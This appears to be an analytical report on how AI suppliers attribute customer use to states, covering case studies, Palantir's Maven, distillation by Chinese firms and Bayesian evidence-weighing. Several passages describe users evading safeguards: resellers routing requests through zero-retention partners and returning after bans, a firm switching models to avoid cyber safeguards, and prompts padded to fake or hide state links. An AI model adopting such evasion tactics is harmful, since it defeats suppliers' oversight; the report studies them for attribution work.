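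OpenAI observed the prompts and the public posts, but it inferred the scale of the wider effort, at least hundreds of staff across China, from the user's drafts. In one draft the user claimed 300 operators in their province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. A police unit reporting to its superiors has a reason to exaggerate such figures, but the drafts also included some embarrassing ones. According to the drafts, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI wrote that it could not prove or disprove all of the user's claims, some of which concerned offline events such as arrests.

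The posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models, so ChatGPT's known role in the campaign was mostly editing its paperwork. A supplier can therefore learn a lot about an operation even when its service contributed very little to it.

### Two Chinese weapons projects

Anthropic's cases of the anti-torpedo proposal and the electronic-warfare software depend more on inference, and outsiders can check much less of them.

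| | Anti-torpedo proposal | Electronic-warfare software |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A Chinese-language specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and a slide deck; a user who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector | Chinese-language software in 12 versions; a default scenario that the user changed mid-project to 12 targets in Taiwan; account metadata and flagged content that pointed to Chinese research institutions |
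| Inferred | The user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy | The user was a defence researcher linked to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences |
| Not established | Which manufacturer; whether the navy had asked for the proposal | Whether the user worked for the academy or only with it; whether any unit adopted the software |

In the anti-torpedo case, the user claimed to be in the American defence sector, but the documents contradict this. The documents are more believable, because the claim took one sentence to type, while a proposal has to suit the people who will approve it. The proposal's length is weaker evidence than it once would have been, since Claude did much of the drafting. The revisions are stronger evidence, because the user repeatedly had Claude act as a hostile reviewer and then corrected the draft, which suggests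 that somebody intended to submit it.

However, companies also write proposals that no customer has requested. The document is good evidence that the user wanted to sell to the navy, but weaker evidence that the navy was already a client. Anthropic was cautious about who the user was, but the Hindustan Times headline, *Anthropic says it caught China using Claude to develop an anti-torpedo weapon*, attributed the use to China, although the user was unidentified and probably worked for an industry employer.

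In the electronic-warfare case, the Taiwanese targets show what the project was about but not who employed the user, since Taiwanese officers and American think tanks also simulate attacks on Taiwan. Anthropic linked the user to the academy through account metadata and content its safeguards had flagged. It described neither, so outsiders can't assess the link any better than they can in the Moonshot case. The user also ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude, so Anthropic probably saw only part of the project.

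CyberScoop reported a similar complaint about Anthropic's November 2025 report on a suspected state hacking campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report included no technical indicators that others could use to check it. Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared such indicators privately. OpenAI's police case is easier to check because anyone can search for a hashtag, but publishing a weapons proposal as evidence would be reckless.

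Even a firm link to a state institution doesn't show that a particular use is military. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Evidence without reading the content

Reading content exposes information about people who have done nothing wrong. The conversations that Chinese AI developers fed into Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users, many of whom had reached Claude through services popular in the United States and Europe. Suppliers therefore have good reasons to find out how much they can learn without reading content.

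In 2025 Microsoft investigated how the Israeli Ministry of Defense, a customer whose identity nobody disputed, was using its services. The Guardian had reported in August that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid that use, but the company promises not to open customers' files in such investigations. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

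In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of the article. They showed that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions without having looked at any recordings.

In May 2025 Microsoft said that an earlier review, which included internal and external checks, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*. Smith partly explained why the later review reached a different result when he acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The second team knew from The Guardian's article what to look for. Business records seem to be useful for confirming a specific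 allegation but much less useful for uncovering one.

Bills can reveal what a customer uses a service for. Suppose a ministry buys 480,000 hours of speech transcription in a month. A call centre would need 3,000 people on the phone for 160 hours each to produce that much audio. If the ministry has no such call centre, the recordings come from somewhere else. Digitising an old archive might explain one such month, but is unlikely to explain a whole year of them.

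Total volume is less useful for identifying purpose. The Associated Press found, in a story carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The war evidently drove the increase, but translating intercepted calls, searching for hostages and choosing targets could all have contributed, and the total doesn't separate them. Microsoft has acknowledged giving some emergency help with hostage rescue in that period.

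The investigation ended in 2026 with the same findings, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that nobody had examined the stored data by then. The article also cites an Israeli newspaper's report that Microsoft had looked into whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. A supplier that relies on business records depends on the staff who write them, and the local sales staff who may know a customer best may also have the most to lose by reporting what they know. Microsoft has since promised an anonymous reporting channel and stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies.

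Another approach is to let software read the conversations and show people only summaries. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of its privacy protections, describes how it works. A language model writes a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each cluster. It drops clusters with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. Finally, another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names.

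*Clio* (2024), which introduced the system, presents the removal of personal details and the minimum cluster size as the system's main protections. These are also its main limits for attribution. The consultant in Mali had one account and an unusual project, so a rule that drops clusters with few users would have removed that work.

Clio is better suited to showing how common a kind of request is. Suppose a supplier is suspicious of an account that drafts briefings in the style of Chinese officials. If Clio's summaries show thousands of customers doing so every month, the style is weak evidence about any one of them. If there is no such cluster, the account is at least unusual. The supplier would still have to read the account's conversations, under whatever rules it has for doing so, to learn why the account drafts these briefings.

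*CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from Clio's summaries despite the tool's privacy protections. A supplier that publishes such summaries, or shares them with a government, can't assume they are anonymous.

### Innocent look-alikes and false clues

Many people with no state link work with text that looks official. Candidates for China's civil service examination practise drafting government documents. A journalist may paste a leaked police report into a chatbot to translate it, and a human rights researcher may do so every week. A role assigned in a prompt is especially weak evidence of a state link. The operator of the daily briefings told Claude to be a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government, but people routinely give chatbots a role to get better answers. A student could also now copy that sentence from Anthropic's report.

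The direction of the work helps to distinguish a journalist from an official. The journalist starts with a finished report and asks what it means, while the official starts with notes, asks for a finished report, and comes back the next week with new figures and a superior's corrections. A series of drafts over several months is much stronger evidence of an official user than one official-looking document, because the pattern of use supports what the content suggests.

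Consultants are harder to attribute to a state, because a bid for state work can look much like the work itself until someone signs a contract. OpenAI found a user connected with Rybar, a Russian network of Telegram and X accounts, who asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no real-world activity that matched the sales pitches. Another user asked for promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client, but OpenAI could not verify that any government had used it.

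Users can also mislead suppliers. In the known cases they have mostly tried to hide a state link, as the supposed American manufacturer and the Hong Kong consultants did. A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the descriptions vague even in progress reports. A user could also fake a state link. A criminal, for instance, could pad prompts with police jargon so that a supplier blames Beijing, and suppliers' reports now describe the jargon and the report formats in some detail. A successful frame-up would look like an ordinary attribution, so nobody can say how often this happens.

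The Takaichi plan is better evidence than any amount of police vocabulary, because facts that were not yet public when the user wrote them are the hardest to fake. But publishing such facts makes them useless as evidence about later users, who can quote them.

Suppliers can't review some customers' conversations because, under a zero data retention agreement, they don't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, so such an agreement is little reason for suspicion. But the reseller platform that served virologists on a state grant used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic found the platform when Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The request had apparently not gone through the platform's usual route. Anthropic learned more from stored conversations, because the platform's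 developers had used ordinary accounts to build their software. In those conversations, the developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals.

Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Other users can avoid suppliers for their most sensitive work. The police user's drafts mentioned provincial teams trying out DeepSeek and Qwen models that they ran themselves, so no supplier held their conversations.

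## Where the output goes

A ministry that has no account with an AI supplier can still benefit from the supplier's model through other people's use of it. A contractor may use the service to write a report or program for the ministry. A vendor may build the service into a product that the ministry uses every day. A firm may distil the model by training its own model on the answers, and the ministry may later run that model.

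The pass-through share is the part of a customer's use whose results reach the state. Without it, a software house that once wrote a leaflet for a police force looks the same as one that works only for the police. How to estimate the share, and how long the evidence for it lasts, depend on the route by which the results reach the state.

### Work that a contractor delivers

A contractor's pass-through share is its AI use for state orders divided by its total AI use. Suppose the Singapore firm from the earlier examples sends a model 40,000 requests a month: 6,000 for a ministry's document system, 30,000 for retail clients and 4,000 to maintain a code library that both projects use. The ministry's share is 15 percent without the library and 25 percent with it. Both figures are defensible, so a range describes the share better than a single number. If the ministry's requests are much longer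 than the others, a count of requests will understate its share, and the supplier should compare the amount of computing used instead.

Anthropic divided the Moscow procurement manager's work into five lines: magnetic sensors, wafers for solar cells in space, oxygen systems for aircrews, a hospital for a National Guard unit, and IT and encryption systems from the state's defence procurement platform. The last two are clearly connected to the state. If each line accounted for the same amount of use, the state's share was between 40 and 100 percent.

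A signed contract is good evidence of who gets the output, while a tender or bid only shows what someone hoped to buy or sell. The China-based operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at local government bureaus, and it's possible that none of the bureaus bought anything.

Code can be better evidence of who the end user is than corporate records. Two Iranian units used Claude to write software that connected to the same surveillance case-management system, Arman. One unit built a web interface for Arman from the system's source code, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. The interface would also be useless to anyone who couldn't log in to Arman.

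The AI supplier's evidence usually ends when the software is delivered. The finished surveillance platform in Mali, for example, sent nothing to Anthropic. Finished software seldom carries any mark of the model that helped write it, and AI suppliers keep conversations for a limited time. The contract may stay in a public database for years, and an investigator who starts from it long afterwards can learn that a ministry received a system, but probably not that an AI service wrote most of it.

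### Products with a model inside

A vendor's pass-through share is the proportion of its product's requests that comes from state users. Suppose a company sells a transcription tool to 50 organisations, three of which are police forces. If those three upload 60 percent of the audio, the share is 60 percent, although they are only 6 percent of the customers. The vendor can calculate this from its billing records. Outsiders have to estimate it from contract values or the number of licences each customer bought.

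Product documentation often names the model. Many business software companies also publish a list of the outside firms that process their customers' data, and an AI supplier may appear on it. Documentation can also link an account to a vendor. Anthropic matched the surveillance platform it traced to the Israeli-Singaporean vendor with a company brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files in 2023. The brochure's presence in those files doesn't mean the military bought the product. Anthropic caught the new platform at the pilot stage and had not found any use of it against real targets.

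An investigator who has a copy of the software can run it and watch which internet addresses it contacts. A call to a model supplier's address is strong evidence that the product depends on that supplier. But a vendor can obscure the call by sending it through its own server, and software on a closed network makes no visible call. The supplier may notice thousands of requests that begin with the same fixed instructions, which can identify the product but not the office that uses it.

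A vendor leaves a trail for as long as its product calls the model. That trail can end suddenly, because the vendor can replace the model without changing anything the user sees.

### Claude in Palantir's software

The best-documented example of the vendor route is the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir builds and the US military uses to find and strike targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documentation. Maven puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. An officer can select a target, compare the weapons nearby and order the strike from the same screen.

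Maven's language features run through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which passes requests to a model from an outside company. On classified networks that model was Claude, under a partnership Palantir announced in November 2024. These language features include answering questions about uploaded documents and building assistants for particular tasks. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, all of whom reach the model through a single vendor.

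The beneficiary is clear on a classified military network, where the pass-through share is close to 100 percent, though NATO allies also use Maven, so some of the output may serve other governments. The share is lower across Palantir's whole business because it sells the same platform to private companies.

Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports from conversations with people at Palantir that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of one of its customised applications. This figure roughly measures how much of the product is Claude. It is easy to confuse with the pass-through share, which is the proportion of Claude's work on that product that goes to the state.

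The first reports of Claude being used in a specific operation concerned the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Two people told Axios that the military had used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether the military used it through Palantir. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military did use it through Palantir, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Albergotti says Claude was on the screens of officials watching the raid, and thinks it played no meaningful role. These accounts are decent evidence that Claude was running but poor evidence of what it contributed, since they rely on unnamed sources and some may share the same ones.

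The evidence about the war with Iran, which began weeks later, is stronger. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the system, that Maven with Claude embedded in it was helping to choose and rank targets. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon confirmed that Claude was key to preparing the strikes. The military hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but it would be wrong to credit that number to Claude, because separate computer-vision models in Maven find objects in the images, and CSIS attributes much of the system's speed to them. The best available estimate of what language models add is an unnamed official's claim, in journalist Katrina Manson's book, that they make targeting a further five times faster.

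As far as the public record shows, Anthropic knew about this use only in general terms. It knew from November 2024 that Palantir would offer Claude on classified networks, and it signed its own contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In a statement in late February 2026, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic knew about the raid. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic asked Palantir afterwards whether its AI had been used. In Albergotti's version, the subject came up at a regular meeting between the companies, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic calls that account false and says it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The versions that include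 a question all place it after the raid. If they are right, Anthropic asked because it couldn't determine from its own records whether its AI had been used.

In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company could neither see how it was used nor shut it down (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic had a motive to say this, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk on the grounds that it might interfere with operations, but the claim is consistent with how classified networks work. It is harder to reconcile with a February statement to Axios by a person familiar with the contract talks, who said Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. If Anthropic had no visibility, that confidence could only have come from what the Pentagon and Palantir told it.

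The supply-chain dispute also produced a legal version of the pass-through share. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have treated every military contractor as having a 100 percent share. After the formal letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of contracts with the department. On that reading, an aircraft maker could keep Claude for its payroll but would have to remove it from its work on a bomber.

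On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would use Maven without Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Other parts of the military were still using Claude while they waited for a replacement. Any finding that a state product runs on a particular model therefore needs a date and the name of the user.

### Copies made by distillation

When a firm distils a model, the pass-through share is zero until a state body uses the resulting model. The share then becomes 100 percent of the exchanges the firm harvested, because every exchange used in training contributes a little to every answer the state body gets. The same applies to any other user, such as a student, so the shares of all the beneficiaries add up to far more than 100 percent. A high share through distillation can therefore come with a very small gain for the state.

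The largest known campaign is the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which is much larger than the account networks Anthropic exposed in February 2026. Anthropic has published two sets of figures for it, which look inconsistent at first. The earlier set comes from a 10 June letter to two US senators, which Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The later set is in Anthropic's September report.

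| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June | May to July |
| Exchanges | More than 28.8 million | More than 151 million |
| Average per day | About 640,000 | About 1.6 million |
| Accounts | Almost 25,000 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools; more than 3,500 at the peak |

The periods overlap by five weeks, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the total from 22 April to the end of July is between about 151 million and 180 million. At least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is plausible given that Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The campaign seems to have accelerated just after Anthropic complained to the Senate. But Anthropic may have later found traffic that it had missed in June, in which case the growth was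 smaller.

The account numbers are harder to reconcile. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second pool, which Alibaba moved its traffic to after the ban on the first, and it could have held the missing 20,000 accounts. But some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic may have decided by September that fewer of them belonged to Alibaba. Each account also sent about 850 requests a day at the peak, whereas the average account in the June letter sent about 1,150 over the whole six weeks.

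The evidence that the traffic came from one operator is fairly strong. Each request carried the same inserted instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), this let Anthropic treat the traffic as one coordinated effort. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. It attributes the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence but has not published the evidence linking the operator to the company.

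Other firms are harder to trace. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries, so there was no SenseTime account to find for those exchanges. Once a firm has the text, the AI provider cannot observe what happens to it. A model trained on the text may repeat Claude's habits or even call itself Claude, but so much of Claude's writing is now on the internet that a model could pick this up without any campaign to copy Claude.

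### From the lab to the state

As with the February campaigns, attributing this one to a company doesn't show that the Chinese state ordered or benefited from it. Official statements have often treated the two claims as one. In April the White House accused China of taking American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale, as Freifeld notes. In September a more careful alert by the FBI and two other US agencies named six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

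There is good evidence that Chinese state bodies use Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen Chinese army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. It also said the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. Reuters could not confirm that every system in the documents it reviewed existed. In June 2025 an unnamed US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in army procurement records, but the official did not publish the records. The police-linked ChatGPT user's drafts also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models.

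The probable army user and the police engineers had also wanted a Chinese model, but Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their requests to Claude, which answered them. Those cases are therefore evidence of demand for Chinese models, but not of what a distilled copy can do.

None of this evidence connects a particular harvest to a particular state system. The exchanges that Anthropic counted for Alibaba date from the spring and summer of 2026, so the Qwen model in a 2025 tender can't have learned from them. An investigator would need a later tender or installation record with the model version in it, and some reason to think that Claude's answers had made that version better at the state's task. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, a ministry can download them without a contract or an account, so there may be no such record.

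US law creates few records that could fill the gap. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Official lists are not a reliable guide to state ties either. The Pentagon listed Alibaba for an affiliation it didn't explain. DeepSeek was not on the Commerce Department's blacklist as of June, although an interagency committee had judged it a national security risk. Freifeld reports that the department held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, so DeepSeek's absence from the list was weak evidence that it had no state ties.

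The Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it. The memo concerned an earlier period and Alibaba's services in general, so even if it was right, it would make state use of Qwen more likely but would not show that the exchanges taken from Claude had reached a military user.

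### What the state could have had anyway

A state's gain from a restricted model is how much more it achieved with the model than it would have with the best alternative. If a free open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have done the job as well, the state gained almost nothing from the restricted one, even if the pass-through share was 100 percent. The size of the gain doesn't affect whether the user is state-linked.

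Sometimes there is direct evidence of what users do without a given AI service. The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the refusal did little to hinder it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military questions.

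The electronic-warfare researcher whom Anthropic linked to the same academy had a local model as well, but used Claude to build the software. That suggests the local model was worse at programming, though the researcher may also have kept it for material too sensitive to send abroad.

The effort people make to get access to a model is also evidence of its value. The platform for virologists returned to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban, although it could already use a competitor's model. Alibaba, which makes one of the leading Chinese models, apparently judged Claude's answers worth the trouble of thousands of false accounts. This evidence is weaker when evasion is easy. Someone who gets Claude through a shared subscription at almost no extra cost may prefer it only slightly.

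According to Anthropic, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, but Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore denied Zhipu only the difference between Fable and the other two models, which may have been small.

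In the Palantir case, Claude was more valuable because there was no alternative. Early in 2026 it was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Michael said adding others took a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models there. As those models come into use, the military's gain from Claude in particular should shrink, even if the number of requests stays the same.

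Timing matters because open models keep improving. Osmonbekov describes the gap between American and Chinese AI as already narrowing. If an open model catches up with a restricted one in six months, the restricted model gave the state a six-month head start. That could decide a hacking campaign against a newly discovered flaw, but would hardly matter to a submarine programme that takes fifteen years.

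Distillation makes it harder to judge whether a customer could have used another model instead. Suppose a police bureau uses Claude through a reseller, and an analyst finds that the latest Qwen would have served just as well. If Qwen is that good partly because Alibaba trained it on Claude's answers, then it isn't an independent alternative. The fair comparison is with the model Alibaba could have built without those answers, which nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce significant gains. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding, and a supplier that wants to keep a doubtful customer has an interest in believing that the customer could go elsewhere.

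## Combining the signals

Suppose an investigator at an AI supplier has learned five things about the Singapore firm from the earlier examples. Company L can veto the firm's budget. A state agency now provides most of the firm's revenue. Several of the firm's engineers hold joint posts at state institutes. Many of its prompts read like parts of a tender. Its AI account shares a payment card with an account the supplier has already traced to the agency. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, and the investigator has to decide how much they prove together.

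That decision needs a precise claim, because "linked to a state" could mean anything from a research grant to orders from a minister. The claim here is that more than half of the account's use is for a state agency. The investigator could test it with a checklist, analysis of competing hypotheses, or Bayesian updating, which uses probabilities.

### A checklist with a cut-off

With a checklist, the investigator counts the signals and acts when the count reaches a fixed number, such as three out of five. The Singapore firm would reach any cut-off. New staff can learn the method quickly, two people who agree on the facts get the same result, and the supplier can tell a customer which facts counted. But every signal has the same weight, so a shared payment card counts as much as a contract that provides most of a firm's income.

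Hacking investigators have argued about such methods for longer than AI suppliers have. For *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) held focus groups with investigators from companies and governments, who unanimously distrusted step-by-step checklists because cases differ too much. They objected mainly to fixing the order of an investigation in advance, but the objection applies to scoring too, since a list written for contractors is little help in assessing a lone consultant with no shareholders, staff or revenue figures.

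An obvious fix is to give the signals different weights. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a report for the US Defense Department, describes each step of a hacking operation by four features: the adversary, its capability, the infrastructure it uses, and the victim. To find out which incidents came from the same adversary, an analyst chooses the features relevant to that question and gives each a weight of up to 1. The security company Trend Micro still uses the model. In its *Threat Attribution Framework*, confidence begins to form when several incidents share patterns across the four features.

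The model fits AI accounts fairly well. The infrastructure is the cards, connections and resellers, and the capability is what the operator does with the AI service. There is often no victim, though, for example when a contractor uses the service to organise a ministry's files. Caltagirone and colleagues also left the model's measure of confidence "purposefully undefined" so that each organisation could decide what it meant. An analyst can use the model to sort evidence but needs another method to turn that evidence into a probability.

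### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. In an example from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi investigators who found that Shia activists in their own country had attacked the state oil company might assume that Iran had given the orders, whether or not the evidence supported it.

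The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates each cell from −2 (the evidence is highly inconsistent with the explanation) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the fewest points against it ranks first. The table for the Singapore firm might look like this, with invented ratings.

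| Evidence | Account mainly serves the agency | Mainly serves company L | Mainly serves private clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's budget veto | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Most revenue from the agency | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Joint posts at state institutes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tender-like tasks | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Shared payment card | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The agency ranks first. Without the table, an investigator thinking only about the agency might have missed the possibility in the middle column, that L could be using the firm for its own business. The firm's invoices to L would help settle whether it is.

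The method has serious faults as a way of reaching a verdict, though. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that it ignores evidence in favour of an explanation. An explanation with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 loses to one with almost nothing in its favour and a single −1. The method also ignores base rates. The agency would rank first in the table above whether one account in two served a state agency or one in 20,000. Dhami et al. (2019) note that the method departs from Bayes' theorem when the explanations start out with very unequal probabilities, as they normally will for an AI supplier, because few customers work for a state.

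Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just learned it and had to use it, and the rest could work as they liked. All 50 read about a captive from an invented region with four tribes, including how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 traits, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. They then estimated the probability that the captive belonged to each tribe.

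Analysts using the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other analysts and 33 for random answers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and it gives no reason to think the method helps. Both groups' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 percent (177 percent with the method and 154 percent without it). The analysts who used the method were much better at judging which traits were informative, but their final estimates were no more accurate.

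Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent cut the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 cut it to 9, and most of that improvement came from the first three people. A supplier could easily copy this by having three investigators estimate separately before they talk to each other. Part of the improvement comes from averaging itself, though, because averaging also made random answers less wrong.

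The analysts had only 14 months of experience on average, and the task gave them every number they needed, which never happens with a real customer. The researchers also scored the answers against a calculation that treats all 12 traits as independent, an assumption that matters a great deal for the Singapore firm.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating starts from the base rate, the share of all customers for whom the claim is true, and adjusts it for each signal. The size of the adjustment is the signal's likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the signal appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose 60 percent of the accounts that mainly serve a state agency belong to firms that earn most of their revenue from such an agency, compared with 5 percent of other accounts. The ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. A signal that is equally common in both groups has a ratio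 of 1 and does not change the estimate.

The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 200 means odds of 1 to 199. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio *n*

The prior odds are the odds before the investigator looks at any signal, and the posterior odds are the odds after combining the signals. The rule holds only if the signals are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that seeing one signal doesn't make another more or less likely, either among accounts that serve a state agency or among accounts that don't.

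All the numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. The prior is 1 in 200, and the last column gives the probability after each signal.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Budget veto | 3 | 3 to 199 | 1.5% |
| Most revenue from the agency | 12 | 36 to 199 | 15% |
| Staff with joint state posts | 4 | 144 to 199 | 42% |
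| Tender-like tasks | 10 | 1,440 to 199 | 88% |
| Payment link to a known account | 2 | 2,880 to 199 | 94% |

The order of the signals doesn't affect the final figure. No single signal would have come close to it, and even the revenue, the strongest of the five, would have left the probability at about 6 percent on its own. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal cases, explains more generally that one clue with a ratio of about 10 is weak evidence, while several independent clues of that strength can be strong, though a low enough prior can still outweigh them all.

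The ratios also expose the trouble with counting ticks. Suppose the cut-off is three signals. One firm has the veto, the joint posts and the payment link, which multiply to 24, so the probability is 11 percent and the checklist catches the firm. Another has only the revenue and the joint posts, which multiply to 48. Its probability is 19 percent, but the checklist clears it. (This assumes that the investigator couldn't check the other signals.)

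A supplier that wants a checklist can give each signal points equal to the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A ratio of 10 is worth 1 point, a ratio of 3 about half a point and a ratio of 2 about 0.3. A customer with a prior probability of 1 in 200 needs 2.3 points to reach even odds.

Failing to find a signal after looking for it is also evidence. In the revenue example, 40 percent of the accounts that serve an agency lack the signal, compared with 95 percent of the others. The ratio for not finding it is therefore 0.42, which cuts the odds by more than half. If the firm refuses to show its accounts, the investigator hasn't learned whether the revenue is missing, so the ratio should stay near 1 unless firms that serve states refuse more often than others.

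The prior is hard to choose because the firm belongs to many groups. The share of accounts that mainly serve a state agency might be 1 in 1,000 among all customers, 1 in 200 among software firms, and 1 in 50 among firms that sell to governments. Narrower groups give better estimates, but the investigator must not count the same fact twice. The 1 in 50 prior already reflects sales to governments, so the likelihood ratio for revenue has to be smaller if the investigator uses that prior. The ratio for a shared payment card also has to be smaller if the investigator opened the file only because of the card and then chose a prior for accounts with such a card. A prior that is too high produces false alarms when a supplier screens all its customers.

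### Signals that share a source

The figure of 94 percent depends on treating the revenue and the tender-like tasks as independent evidence, but both come from the same contract. A firm that depends on one agency's orders has to write tenders to win them, even if most of its AI use is for other customers. Among firms that earn most of their revenue from an agency, perhaps 75 percent of those whose accounts mainly serve the agency show tender-like tasks, and 60 percent of the others do. The tasks then multiply the ratio of 12 for revenue by only 1.25, which makes the combined ratio 15 instead of 120.

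Replacing 120 with 15 lowers the product of the ratios from 2,880 to 360. The odds become 360 to 199, a probability of 64 percent. This one correction to the arithmetic raises the chance that the claim is wrong from about 1 in 15 to more than 1 in 3, with no new evidence about the firm.

The signals may overlap further. For example, the engineers with joint posts may have come to the firm through L, under the same agreement that gave L its veto. If those two signals together are worth 5 instead of 12, the probability falls to 43 percent.

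*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on trust between computer systems, calls this mistake double counting, which it defines as combining two opinions when the evidence for one depends on the evidence for the other. For example, if five newspapers all rely on the supplier's announcement to report that an account belongs to a Chinese institute, the investigator has only one source.

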